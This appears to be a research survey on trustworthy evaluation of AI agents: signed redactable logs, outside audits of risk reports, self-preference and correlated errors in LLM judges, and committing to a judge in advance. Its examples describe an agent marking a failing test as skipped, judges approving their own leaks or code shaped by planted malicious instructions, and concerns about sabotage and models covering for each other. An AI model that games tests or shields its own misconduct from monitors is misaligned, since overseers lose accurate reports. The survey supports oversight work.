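3. As soon as the run ends, it signs the root together with the number of entries and an identifier for the run.
4. The operator deletes entries 1, 3 and 4 and their salts. It passes on the other five entries with their salts, the signature, and the hashes that stand in for the missing entries.
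5. A checking program recomputes the root and verifies the signature before the judge reads anything.

```
                          root
                 /                  \
            h1234                    h5678
           /     \                  /     \
        h12       h34            h56       h78
       /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     h1    h2   h3    h4      h5    h6   h7    h8
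   hidden shown hidden hidden shown shown shown shown
```

A single entry in a tree of this size takes three other hashes to check, so five separate checks would use fifteen. Checking all five together takes only two, h1 and h34, because the program can compute the rest from the disclosed entries:

h1234 = H(H(h1 ‖ h2) ‖ h34)

h5678 = H(H(h5 ‖ h6) ‖ H(h7 ‖ h8))

root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the operator edits an entry or swaps two of them, the root changes and the signature no longer fits. An entry from another task would need a place in this tree, which it doesn't have. The operator can't quietly shorten the log either, because the signature covers the number eight, and the program expects an entry or a covering hash for every position. (Implementations also add one prefix before hashing an entry and a different one before hashing a pair. Otherwise someone could present a pair of joined hashes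 as if it were an entry.)

The salts keep the removed text hidden. If the log stored each test result in its own field as the single word "pass" or "fail", and the recorder hashed that word without a salt, anyone who received the hash could hash both words and see which one matched. Entry 8 would be hardly safer without a salt, since 42 tests can divide into passed, failed and skipped in only 946 ways, and a laptop could try them all in an instant. With a random 128-bit salt, a guesser would have to combine each candidate with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts. Each entry needs its own salt, because disclosing an entry also discloses its salt.

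The recorder also has to divide the log into units before anyone knows what will need removing. If entry 7 is a single unit, the operator must show or hide all of it. The operator can show "marks the failing test as skipped" and withhold the explanation about the retired service only if the recorder hashed the action and the comment separately. Dividing the log more finely than that is risky, as the "41 pass" example suggests, so the recorder should keep each test summary in one piece.

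### Redactable and sanitizable signatures

According to Kissel's *Policy-Based Redactable Signatures*, two groups defined the idea at the same time. Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng (2002), in *Content Extraction Signatures*, wanted to let the holder of a signed document pass on selected parts that a third party could still verify. Johnson, Molnar, Song and Wagner called their version a redactable signature.

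In the simplest construction that Kissel describes, the signer splits the document into blocks and signs each one separately, together with its position and a random string that is the same for the whole document. To redact a block, the holder deletes it and its signature. This needs no tree, but it takes as many signatures as there are blocks. It also has a weakness that matters for logs. Deleting a block from the middle leaves a gap in the numbering, but a verifier can't tell that the last few blocks were deleted unless the signer also signed the total number of blocks.

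Johnson and colleagues used a Merkle tree much like the one above, but avoided having to store a separate salt for every entry, which would mean a million salts for a log with a million entries. The signer keeps one random seed and derives every salt from it through a second tree, in which each value generates the two below it. To disclose entries 5 to 8, the operator hands over the one value from which their four salts are derived. That value doesn't help anyone compute the salts of entries 1 to 4.

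According to Kissel, this construction guarantees only that nobody can forge a redacted document. It lacks *transparency*, the property that a redacted document looks just like one that the signer wrote that way. Cryptographers have good reason to want transparency, because a visible gap can reveal what was removed. *Redactable Signatures for Tree-Structured Data* gives the example of a medical record with a blank where an HIV test would be, which tells the recipient that the patient took the test. A judge, though, needs to see that something was removed, so the operator has to accept that a gap can reveal information. If the operator removed entry 7, a careful reader would see "1 fails", a gap and then "1 skipped", and could guess most of what was missing.

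The fourth goal, control over what the operator may remove, is less settled. Content extraction signatures let the signer attach a policy stating which parts a holder may extract. Kissel treats signer control as a partly open problem and proposes schemes in which the policy can be any combination of AND and OR conditions, such as "entry 7, and either entry 6 or entry 8, must remain". Kissel also concludes that redactable signatures must become faster to be practical. A simpler method is enough for a recorder, which could sign a list of mandatory positions along with the root. The checking program would then reject any log that lacks one of them. For the coding agent, a rule fixed before the run could make every test result and every change to a test mandatory, and leave the agent's notes removable.

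Sanitizable signatures, which Ateniese and colleagues introduced, permit replacement as well as deletion:

| | Redactable signature | Sanitizable signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who can edit the signed text | Anyone who holds it | A censor whom the signer names |
| Permitted edits | Deletion, with a mark in its place | Any new wording in the parts that the signer designated |
| Reversible | No | Yes, by the censor |
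| Proof of who edited | Not built in | The signer can prove that the censor did it |

One of their examples is a medical study that needs the time between treatments but not the exact dates. A censor could shift the dates and keep the intervals, which would be lost if the dates were deleted. For judging, though, letting the censor substitute wording is mostly a hazard, because a language model that rewrites a text may add details of its own, as Jeon and colleagues found. If it added one in a part of the log that the signer had opened to editing, a sanitizable signature would still be valid. The signer could later prove that the censor had changed the entry, but the judge would already have returned its verdict.

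### Credentials, content labels and zero-knowledge proofs

Digital identity documents are probably the most familiar use of these methods. A *selective-disclosure credential* lets someone prove their age to a shop without showing their address. In SD-JWT, an internet standard for such credentials, the issuer salts and hashes each field and signs the list of hashes. The holder then reveals only the fields they choose, along with the salts for those fields. SD-JWT uses a list rather than a tree because an identity card has few fields. The issuer can make fields mandatory simply by leaving them permanently readable. The issuer may also add decoy hashes to hide the number of undisclosed fields, but this suits logs less well because a judge should be able to count the entries withheld from it.

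C2PA, a standard for recording where photographs, videos and other media came from, has rules closer to what a log needs. Each file carries a signed record of separate statements about, for example, the camera, the location or any edits. The signature covers the hashes of the statements, so a later editor can delete a photographer's location from an earlier record without invalidating it. The editor must then list the deletion in their own record. Editors may not delete statements about actions, such as cropping or compositing. Applied to the coding agent's log, this rule would let an operator drop entry 4 but not entry 7.

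A zero-knowledge proof can go further, because it can establish facts about text that stays hidden. The operator publishes a redacted log m′ and proves that it knows a full log m and a signature σ such that

Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1 and m′ = f(m)

where pk is the recorder's public key and f is a permitted edit. The proof reveals nothing else about m. The recorder no longer has to cut the log into the right pieces beforehand, since f can delete any stretch of text that the rules allow. The operator can also prove statements about the missing parts, such as "every removed entry is a note by the agent" or "the full log contains exactly three test runs". Cryptographers developed this approach largely for photographs, where a newspaper might want to crop or shrink a signed picture and prove that it did nothing more.

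For agents' reports, the hard part is defining f. "Delete entries of type *note*" is easy to express as a computation, but "delete language that sounds overconfident" would require the operator to run a language model inside the proof, and proofs about large models still take a lot of computation. Protected hardware could instead apply the edit and sign the result, much as it can check redacted program code against an allow-list.

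### Few applications to AI transcripts so far

Almost no one has applied these methods to language model transcripts yet, and the closest systems, all from 2026, serve purposes other than preparing a log for a judge.

*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for conversations with chatbots, which courts have begun to see as evidence. Users edit earlier prompts and regenerate answers, so a conversation branches, and a single chain of hashes doesn't fit it. VCT chains the question-and-answer pairs within each branch, combines the ends of the branches into a Merkle root for the conversation, and combines the conversations into a root for the whole account, which the user and the server both sign. To share an excerpt, the system arranges the chosen pairs in a new chain, and both parties must sign its end. In a test with 21 KB of text, the extra data took up 0.9% of the space, and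 the main operations took a few milliseconds at most. But an operator in a dispute with the agent's developer couldn't count on the developer to sign an excerpt, whereas a redactable signature would let the operator share one without a new signature from the developer.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which actions an agent may take, keeps an audit log that can still be verified after some of its content is erased. Each row contains the hash of the previous row, and the hashes cover a digest of the content rather than the content itself. The operator can therefore erase old content for privacy and still prove that a decision was made and what the outcome was. The system records each erasure as a new row in the log.

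*Right to History* (February 2026) borrows from the public logs of web certificates, where anyone can check that nobody has changed past entries. The paper says that no one had yet used such logs to audit the actions of AI agents at the level of the operating system. Size isn't the obstacle, because in earlier work by Crosby and Wallach, which the paper cites, a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

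### Who writes the log

All of this shows that a recorder signed certain entries and that the operator hasn't changed them since. But a signature is just as valid on an invented entry, so the recorder must be separate from the agent. For entry 8, the program that runs the tests should record and sign the result, and the agent should have no access to the signing key.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show what outside records add. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent, a server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that delivers the messages each keep a log. For one email, the three logs agree. The server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, the gateway delivered the message four seconds later, and the recipient and the hash of the attachment match. For another email, the agent's log contains a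 confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's log contains no permission. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim. An auditor with only the agent's signed, hash-chained log would have found the confirmation and might well have accepted it.

Zhao separates integrity, meaning that nobody altered the recorded entries, from completeness, meaning that the log includes every event. Signatures help only with integrity. To test completeness, an auditor needs a second record, made at a point that every relevant action has to pass through. For example, the coding agent's company could allow tests to run only on a server that numbers each run. Any run missing from the log would then leave a gap in the numbering. This wouldn't catch an agent that ran the tests somewhere else.

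An operator who controls the recorder's key could also rebuild the entire log a week later and sign it again. *aiAuthZ* lets operators deposit the latest hash in storage they don't control, and says that a full rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with such a copy.

A judge also needs a way to respond to gaps. Zhao allows three findings about a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. An undecidable finding includes the name of the missing record. A judge that can only accept or reject has to treat a lost test result as a pass or a failure, and neither is right. Allowing an undecidable finding would at least give the agent's developer a reason to keep the records.

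### Authentic excerpts that mislead

A redacted log can satisfy every check and still mislead the judge. If the operator had permission to remove entry 7, the judge would see the failures fall from two to one to none, next to an unexplained "skipped". Fixed rules about mandatory entries can prevent this when logs have a regular form, but they don't work well for long prose reports, where a paragraph's importance depends on the argument around it. For those reports, the usual remedy is to have an outsider read the full text and state publicly whether the missing parts would change the conclusion.

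AI companies have begun to do this with reports on their own models. In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The public version omitted five passages. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received the full text, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the redactions by four criteria: their general nature and scope, whether the stated reasons for them held up, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

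Anthropic had labelled four passages as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR broadly accepted the labels, though it would have added "operational security" to the public safety one. It thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly affect METR's conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, and criticised several of the supporting arguments.

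Some of the information that changed METR's assessment was not even in the unredacted report. Anthropic disclosed it privately while answering more than two dozen questions from METR. METR had planned to list a significant issue about whether the training tasks rewarded power-seeking, but reduced it to a minor one after learning more about how Anthropic had checked. It also learned that an automated scan had failed on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic also told METR that an experiment on hidden sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have included each of these facts in the report. Neither a signature over the full report nor a review limited to its redacted passages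 would have revealed them.

Such a review can also change the report, so readers need to know which draft the reviewer approved. METR (2025) saw both versions of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and the exchange led to several revisions of the report and the review. For Opus 4.6, METR wrote separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions, and METR (2026) promised an update if later changes materially affected its opinions. A reviewer could identify the draft exactly by publishing a salted hash of the full text it read.

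A shorter form of the practice is spreading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Sato, of METR, gave a similar assurance about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and listed the kinds of material left out of the public version, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato called the arrangement reasonable for a public document that wasn't meant as "a robust formal oversight artifact". That limit is fair, since readers still have to trust METR, and METR still depends on the companies for access.

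Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose firmer arrangements in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The public would get a summary or redacted version of an audit, while company boards and in some cases regulators would get the full version. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and companies couldn't shop around for a favourable auditor. But only the highest of their four levels of assurance would rule out the company having deceived its auditor in some important way, and they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. The Canadian government's advice to evaluators, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also varies disclosure by audience. It asks evaluators who can't publish a dangerous set of test questions to describe how they made and validated the set, so that readers have some basis for judging the results.

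No outsider could read every log of a coding agent that finishes thousands of tasks a day, but a company could have an outside reviewer read a random sample in full. The reviewer should list the facts that the judge didn't see rather than just give a second opinion on the fix, because the full logs would expose the reviewer to the same confident notes that the operator removed to protect the judge. The operator could then add those facts to the redacted log in neutral wording, run the judge again and count how many verdicts change.

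## Judging with a different model

Redaction controls what the judge reads, but it doesn't help much if the judge is the model that wrote the report. Such a judge repeats the agent's mistakes, and it tends to grade work leniently when the work appears earlier in the same conversation and to rate text highly when it resembles its own writing. Starting a new conversation mostly fixes the leniency, and using a judge from another developer reduces the preference for familiar writing. Shared mistakes are the hardest to avoid, because models from different developers make many of the same ones.

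### Leniency towards one's own actions

Coding agents often review their own changes as the last step of a task, in the same conversation. This is convenient and takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the log. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much it reduces accuracy. They had ten models rate code changes and computer actions in different arrangements. In one, the action appeared in the model's own earlier turn before the user asked for a rating. In another, the user pasted the same action into a new conversation.

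GPT-5 rated its own fixes for real software bugs, and test suites showed which fixes worked. In a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing fixes almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). The AUC fell to 0.92 when the fix was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in a single turn. Its ratings rose mostly for fixes that failed. In a test with insecure code, the model was five times as likely to approve a change that followed a planted malicious instruction. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them.

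The effect depends on where the action appears and hardly at all on who the prompt says took it. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. A larger reasoning budget didn't consistently help.

A developer can easily miss the problem in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes as if they were its own earlier output, its AUC stayed at 0.99. A monitor tested only on stored examples from other models can therefore look much better than it will be when it reviews its own work. These experiments mostly used single actions, so the size of the effect in a session of several hours is unknown. But any operator can move the log into a new conversation with little effort.

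### Preference for one's own writing

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. To tell which, one has to keep the answer the same and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical information service. Each of the eight then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, which gave 4,960 rankings. The answers were unnamed and shown in random order. Another 6,400 rankings covered simulated consultations with patients, and 2,400 tested changes to the judging set-up, for 13,760 judgements in all.

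Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the rank that an answer gets from its own model with the average rank it gets from the others:

D_jq = (1/(J − 1)) Σ_{k≠j} r_kqj − r_jqj

J is the number of judges, and r_kqj is the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer to question q, where 1 is best. Suppose a model ranks its own answer 2nd, and the other seven judges rank it 3rd, 3rd, 4th, 4th, 4th, 5th and 5th. Their average rank is 4, so the bias is 4 − 2 = 2 places. If the answer were better, all eight judges should rank it higher, so its quality alone would not increase the difference.

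All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The middle columns below are derived from the study's reported win rates and average ranks.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the other seven gave them | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
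| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5's figure is moderate because the other judges already placed its answers second on average, which left it only about one place to gain, and it gained nearly all of that. The Qwen models show the opposite problem with counting wins. The smaller one placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, even though it ranked them above a competitor's in only 18.8% of comparisons. Raw scores mislead too. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of five than the other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

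The judges in the main experiment showed this bias even though the authors' names were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with every answer labelled by author, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. So the preference must come mostly from the text itself, perhaps from its style, format or choice of evidence. Removing the scoring criteria made no difference (1.26 places on 100 questions). In the simulated consultations the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear change as the conversations got longer.

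The formula measures how far a judge departs from the others, who may be wrong, and a review by physicians is still incomplete. A judge might rank its own answer highly because the answer agrees with what the model has learned, which may be true. For an operator who wants a separate evaluator, this matters less than it seems, because the verdict depends on who wrote the report either way, and a model will approve of its false beliefs as readily as its true ones.

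Another model from the same developer may not be a much better judge. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. This average includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so Ansari and colleagues say they cannot tell whether judges also favor a sibling model from the same family. The size of the average suggests that they do, because if judges were neutral toward their sibling's answer, the average would be roughly half their bias toward their own.

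*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, since none of its judges rated its own output. Models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers in 9,312 judgements. The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased, each supporting its own family's answers by 0.076 more than the other judges did. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 and the others gave them 0.544, while the Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the others gave them 0.421. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest made Qwen look heavily biased (a difference of 0.160) and Yi look neutral (−0.004), because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

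The corrected preference ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. Controlling for human ratings of quality on a subset of the pairs didn't shrink it. Replacing a panel balanced across families with one in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

Familiarity probably explains part of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other answers. Adding these probabilities to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because the same feature of a text may make it both predictable to a judge and likely to score well.

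In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight of the 20 models tested favoured their own answers, nine did the opposite, and three showed no clear bias. Each model judged pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Its bias was how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

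This disagrees with the medical study, in which every judge favoured itself. The models, tasks and measures all differ, so it's hard to say why. An operator has to measure the bias of the particular judge they use. A judge that marks its own work down is not a safe choice either, because it may reject good fixes.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with a better prompt. The judge had to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the verdict. This reduced the bias of the most biased models by 31.5% on average. The prompt is worth using if the judge has to be a related model, but a reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat with a bias of about 0.21, well above the 0.08 that the researchers treat as acceptable.

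### When different models make the same mistakes

An operator may hope to escape one judge's errors by asking several judges and taking a vote. How much this helps depends on whether they err on the same items. Suppose the errors of n judges have the same variance σ², and each pair of judges has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging m independent judges would give σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective size of the panel:

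n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent judges. Ten such judges are equivalent to about 1.6. The limit for a panel of any size is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so two judges with uncorrelated errors would be better than any such panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been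 independent.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped. Unanimity is weaker confirmation than it looks, since the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

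Choosing one judge from each developer didn't restore independence. The effective size of that seven-member panel was 1.93, slightly less than before. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors (0.60). Step-by-step reasoning also made the errors more alike.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and some of the "errors" are just disagreements with most people. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67. On the same kind of task, groups of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8. Kohli didn't test open-ended work such as code review, where the correlation may be higher or lower.

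Common origins explain some of the overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more often on wrong answers if they have the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. In one extreme case, two Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which is consistent with one being built on the other. More accurate models also made more similar errors, and this is harder to avoid by choosing a different model.

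Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Their measure corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. If they actually coincide on 91%, they have covered half of the distance between chance and complete overlap, and their similarity is 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

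In a test by Goel and colleagues with nine judges and 39 other models, judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same test, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, but it is what one would expect if a judge with no answer key accepts whatever it would have answered itself.

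Newer measurements support this. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and checked their verdicts against human ones. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with the humans (Cohen's kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.28, where 0 is chance). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. In most of these cases, the judges picked a winner and the annotator saw a tie. Only one person labelled each pair, so some of the disagreements may be human mistakes.

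Here too, judges favoured related models, by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of twelve combinations of judge and author. But two judges from the same family agreed with each other about as often as two judges from different families. Knowing a judge's developer therefore helps predict which reports it will favour, but helps little in predicting which mistakes it will share with other judges.

Reading a judge's explanation won't reveal these mistakes, because the explanations consistently supported the wrong answer. When a verdict was wrong, human readers could identify that verdict from the explanation 87% of the time, and the right verdict only 2% of the time.

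A model's description of itself may also match other models' judgments better than people's. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits, then had 151 people and three judge models rate samples of their behaviour. The judge models never rated models from their own developer. On responsiveness, roughly whether a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain the gap. Contreras calls the result suggestive, since it concerns one trait out of five and a single uncorrected test (p = 0.04). If it holds up, a company that checks a model's account of itself against another model's ratings could find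 good agreement where human ratings would show little.

Judges may also favour AI-written text in general. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which judge models seemed to prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones. The preference depended more on length and wording than on whether the judge could tell who had written the answer, and some long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. Safety researchers also worry that a capable model might deliberately cover for a copy of itself. Experiments by Khullar and colleagues show that a model can fail to flag its own harmful actions without any such plan, so an operator who sees this can't conclude that the models are colluding.

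### Choosing the judge

For the coding agent, the operator should first rule out closely related models as judges: the agent's own model, other models from its developer, and models that started from the same base weights. Models from different developers can also be closely related, because one may have been trained on text generated by the other. Developers often don't publish enough about their training data to rule this out, and the operator then has to infer the relationship from how the models behave.

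The operator can also test candidate judges on the finished work collected for the ablations, which comes with verdicts from hidden tests. Each candidate reads the logs in a new conversation and returns its verdicts. Kohli's estimate of effective panel size stabilized after about 200 items, which gives a rough idea of how many tasks are needed. Without known answers, the operator can only compare the judges with each other, as peer prediction does, and errors the judges share then look like confirmation.

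Overall accuracy is the wrong number to choose by. What matters most is how a judge performs when the agent has failed. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 tasks and gets 100 of them wrong, and two candidate judges give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Judge | Bad fixes accepted (of 100) | Good fixes rejected (of 900) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, related to the agent | 60 | 40 | 90% |
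| Weaker model, unrelated to the agent | 30 | 170 | 80% |

The weaker judge is wrong twice as often. It lets through half as many bad fixes but rejects 130 more good ones, so it is the better choice only if a bad fix in the company's software costs the company more than about four times as much as a needless rejection. That's quite likely for a billing system, but it may not be for an internal prototype.

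A judge needs to understand the task as well as be independent. Yang and colleagues exclude any judge that picks the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with an obvious difference in quality, because a judge that guesses at random can look unbiased. This test is easy to pass. Gozel's check is stricter and has the judge try to solve the task itself. If the judge compares pairs of answers, the operator should also show it each pair in both orders. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the Gemma judge picked a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the order changed, mostly because it tended to choose the first answer.

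Goel and colleagues found that similarity to the model being judged affected smaller judges' scores more, so a small judge needs to be especially unlike the agent. Kohli also cites a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no statistical correction can reduce the number of known answers needed by more than half. As agents improve, fewer models will be both unrelated to the best agent and good enough to judge it.

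An operator that uses several judges should add another only when it catches failures that the current ones miss. Kohli suggests treating a panel's results with caution when the panel's effective size is less than half its actual size. In that study, removing a judge improved the majority vote in six of nine cases. A judge that isn't a language model may add more than another language model would. For example, a hidden test that checks an invoice dated the 31st doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the complaint, and a person can check facts that aren't in the log. To save people's time, the operator can send them only the cases where a strong related judge and a weaker unrelated one disagree, plus a random sample of the cases where they agree.

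This testing also gives the operator a list of judges and a good idea of which are lenient, so the operator should commit to a judge before the agent's report arrives.

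## Fixing the judge before the report is seen

*Judge shopping* means choosing or changing the judge after seeing the report, in order to get a favourable verdict. An operator who has tested several candidate judges knows which are lenient and can pick one of those. After a rejection, the operator can also switch models, reword the rubric or change the sampling settings, rerun the evaluation until it returns "accept", and file that result.

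A few tries are enough. Suppose each of ten judge configurations accepts a certain bad fix with probability 0.2, and they err independently. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89

Real judges share many of their errors, which lowers the figure. If all ten always agreed, it would be 0.2. But an operator who already knows which judge is lenient doesn't need ten tries. Shopping for a judge can also produce wrongful rejections. If each judge wrongly rejects a good fix with probability 0.1, someone who wants a rejection will find one among ten judges with probability 0.65.

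### How much room there is to shop

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) built 60 judges by combining ten models, three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions and was given the correct answers. All 60 judges agreed on 429 of the answers, so choosing a different judge would not have changed those verdicts. On the 47 most disputed answers, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

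All 60 judges were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but they made different kinds of errors. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong acceptances, compared with 52.4% with the longest. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the operator's judge wouldn't notice that the operator had picked a lenient one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of their correct labels from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts, which probably inflates the accuracy figures. A judge of code changes usually has no answer key, so an operator may have more room to choose a lenient judge.

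Shopping for a favorable judge is even more effective when the result is a statistic computed from many verdicts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt wording produced a statistically significant effect. A reader could hardly tell an analysis chosen this way from an honest one. A company could choose its judge model and prompt wording in the same way to announce a significant improvement in its agent.

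AI companies have done something similar with models in place of judges. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of N estimated scores is, on average, higher than any one of them:

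E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

To measure the benefit, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, a difference within the margin of error, so chance alone put four other models between the two entries. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They want the organisers to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants.

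### The protocol, step by step

An operator can rule out most judge shopping by fixing the judge before the report exists:

1. The operator chooses a judge by testing it on work with known verdicts.
2. The operator splits the judge's weights into blocks, hashes each block and builds a Merkle tree over the hashes.
3. The operator writes a *manifest*, which lists everything else that affects the verdict, along with the root of the tree.
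4. The operator signs a commitment to the manifest. A public log records it with the date and the tasks it covers, such as "all fixes to the billing system in March".
5. The agent does its work. The recorder signs the root of the agent's log, which binds the agent's developer to the report.
6. The operator redacts the log by the rules in the manifest and runs the judge as many times as the manifest specifies.
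7. The operator publishes the verdict and opens the commitment, or states when it will. Hashes of the original log, the redacted log, the full prompt and the judge's output go with the verdict.

For grant evaluation, Bicakci combines the evidence from the last step in one signed bundle and adds a timestamp from an outside authority. An appeal board can then check that the agency evaluated the file the applicant submitted.

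The log has to be public because an operator could backdate a commitment that it kept private. It could also commit to ten judges and later open only the commitment to the most lenient one. If outsiders can read the whole log and every entry names its tasks, they can count the commitments for each task and object to a second one. They also need a rule for a commitment that the operator refuses to open, and the safest is to treat the verdict as void. Software developers already use such logs for signed models. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log helps a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.

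Fixing the judge in advance takes a modest amount of work. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) sealed six sets of rubrics, the judge settings, the sample and the order of submission in a hashed manifest before making 129,770 judge calls. The calls took a day and cost $237. But the authors registered the plan in their own version-control system, so readers have to trust them about the date.

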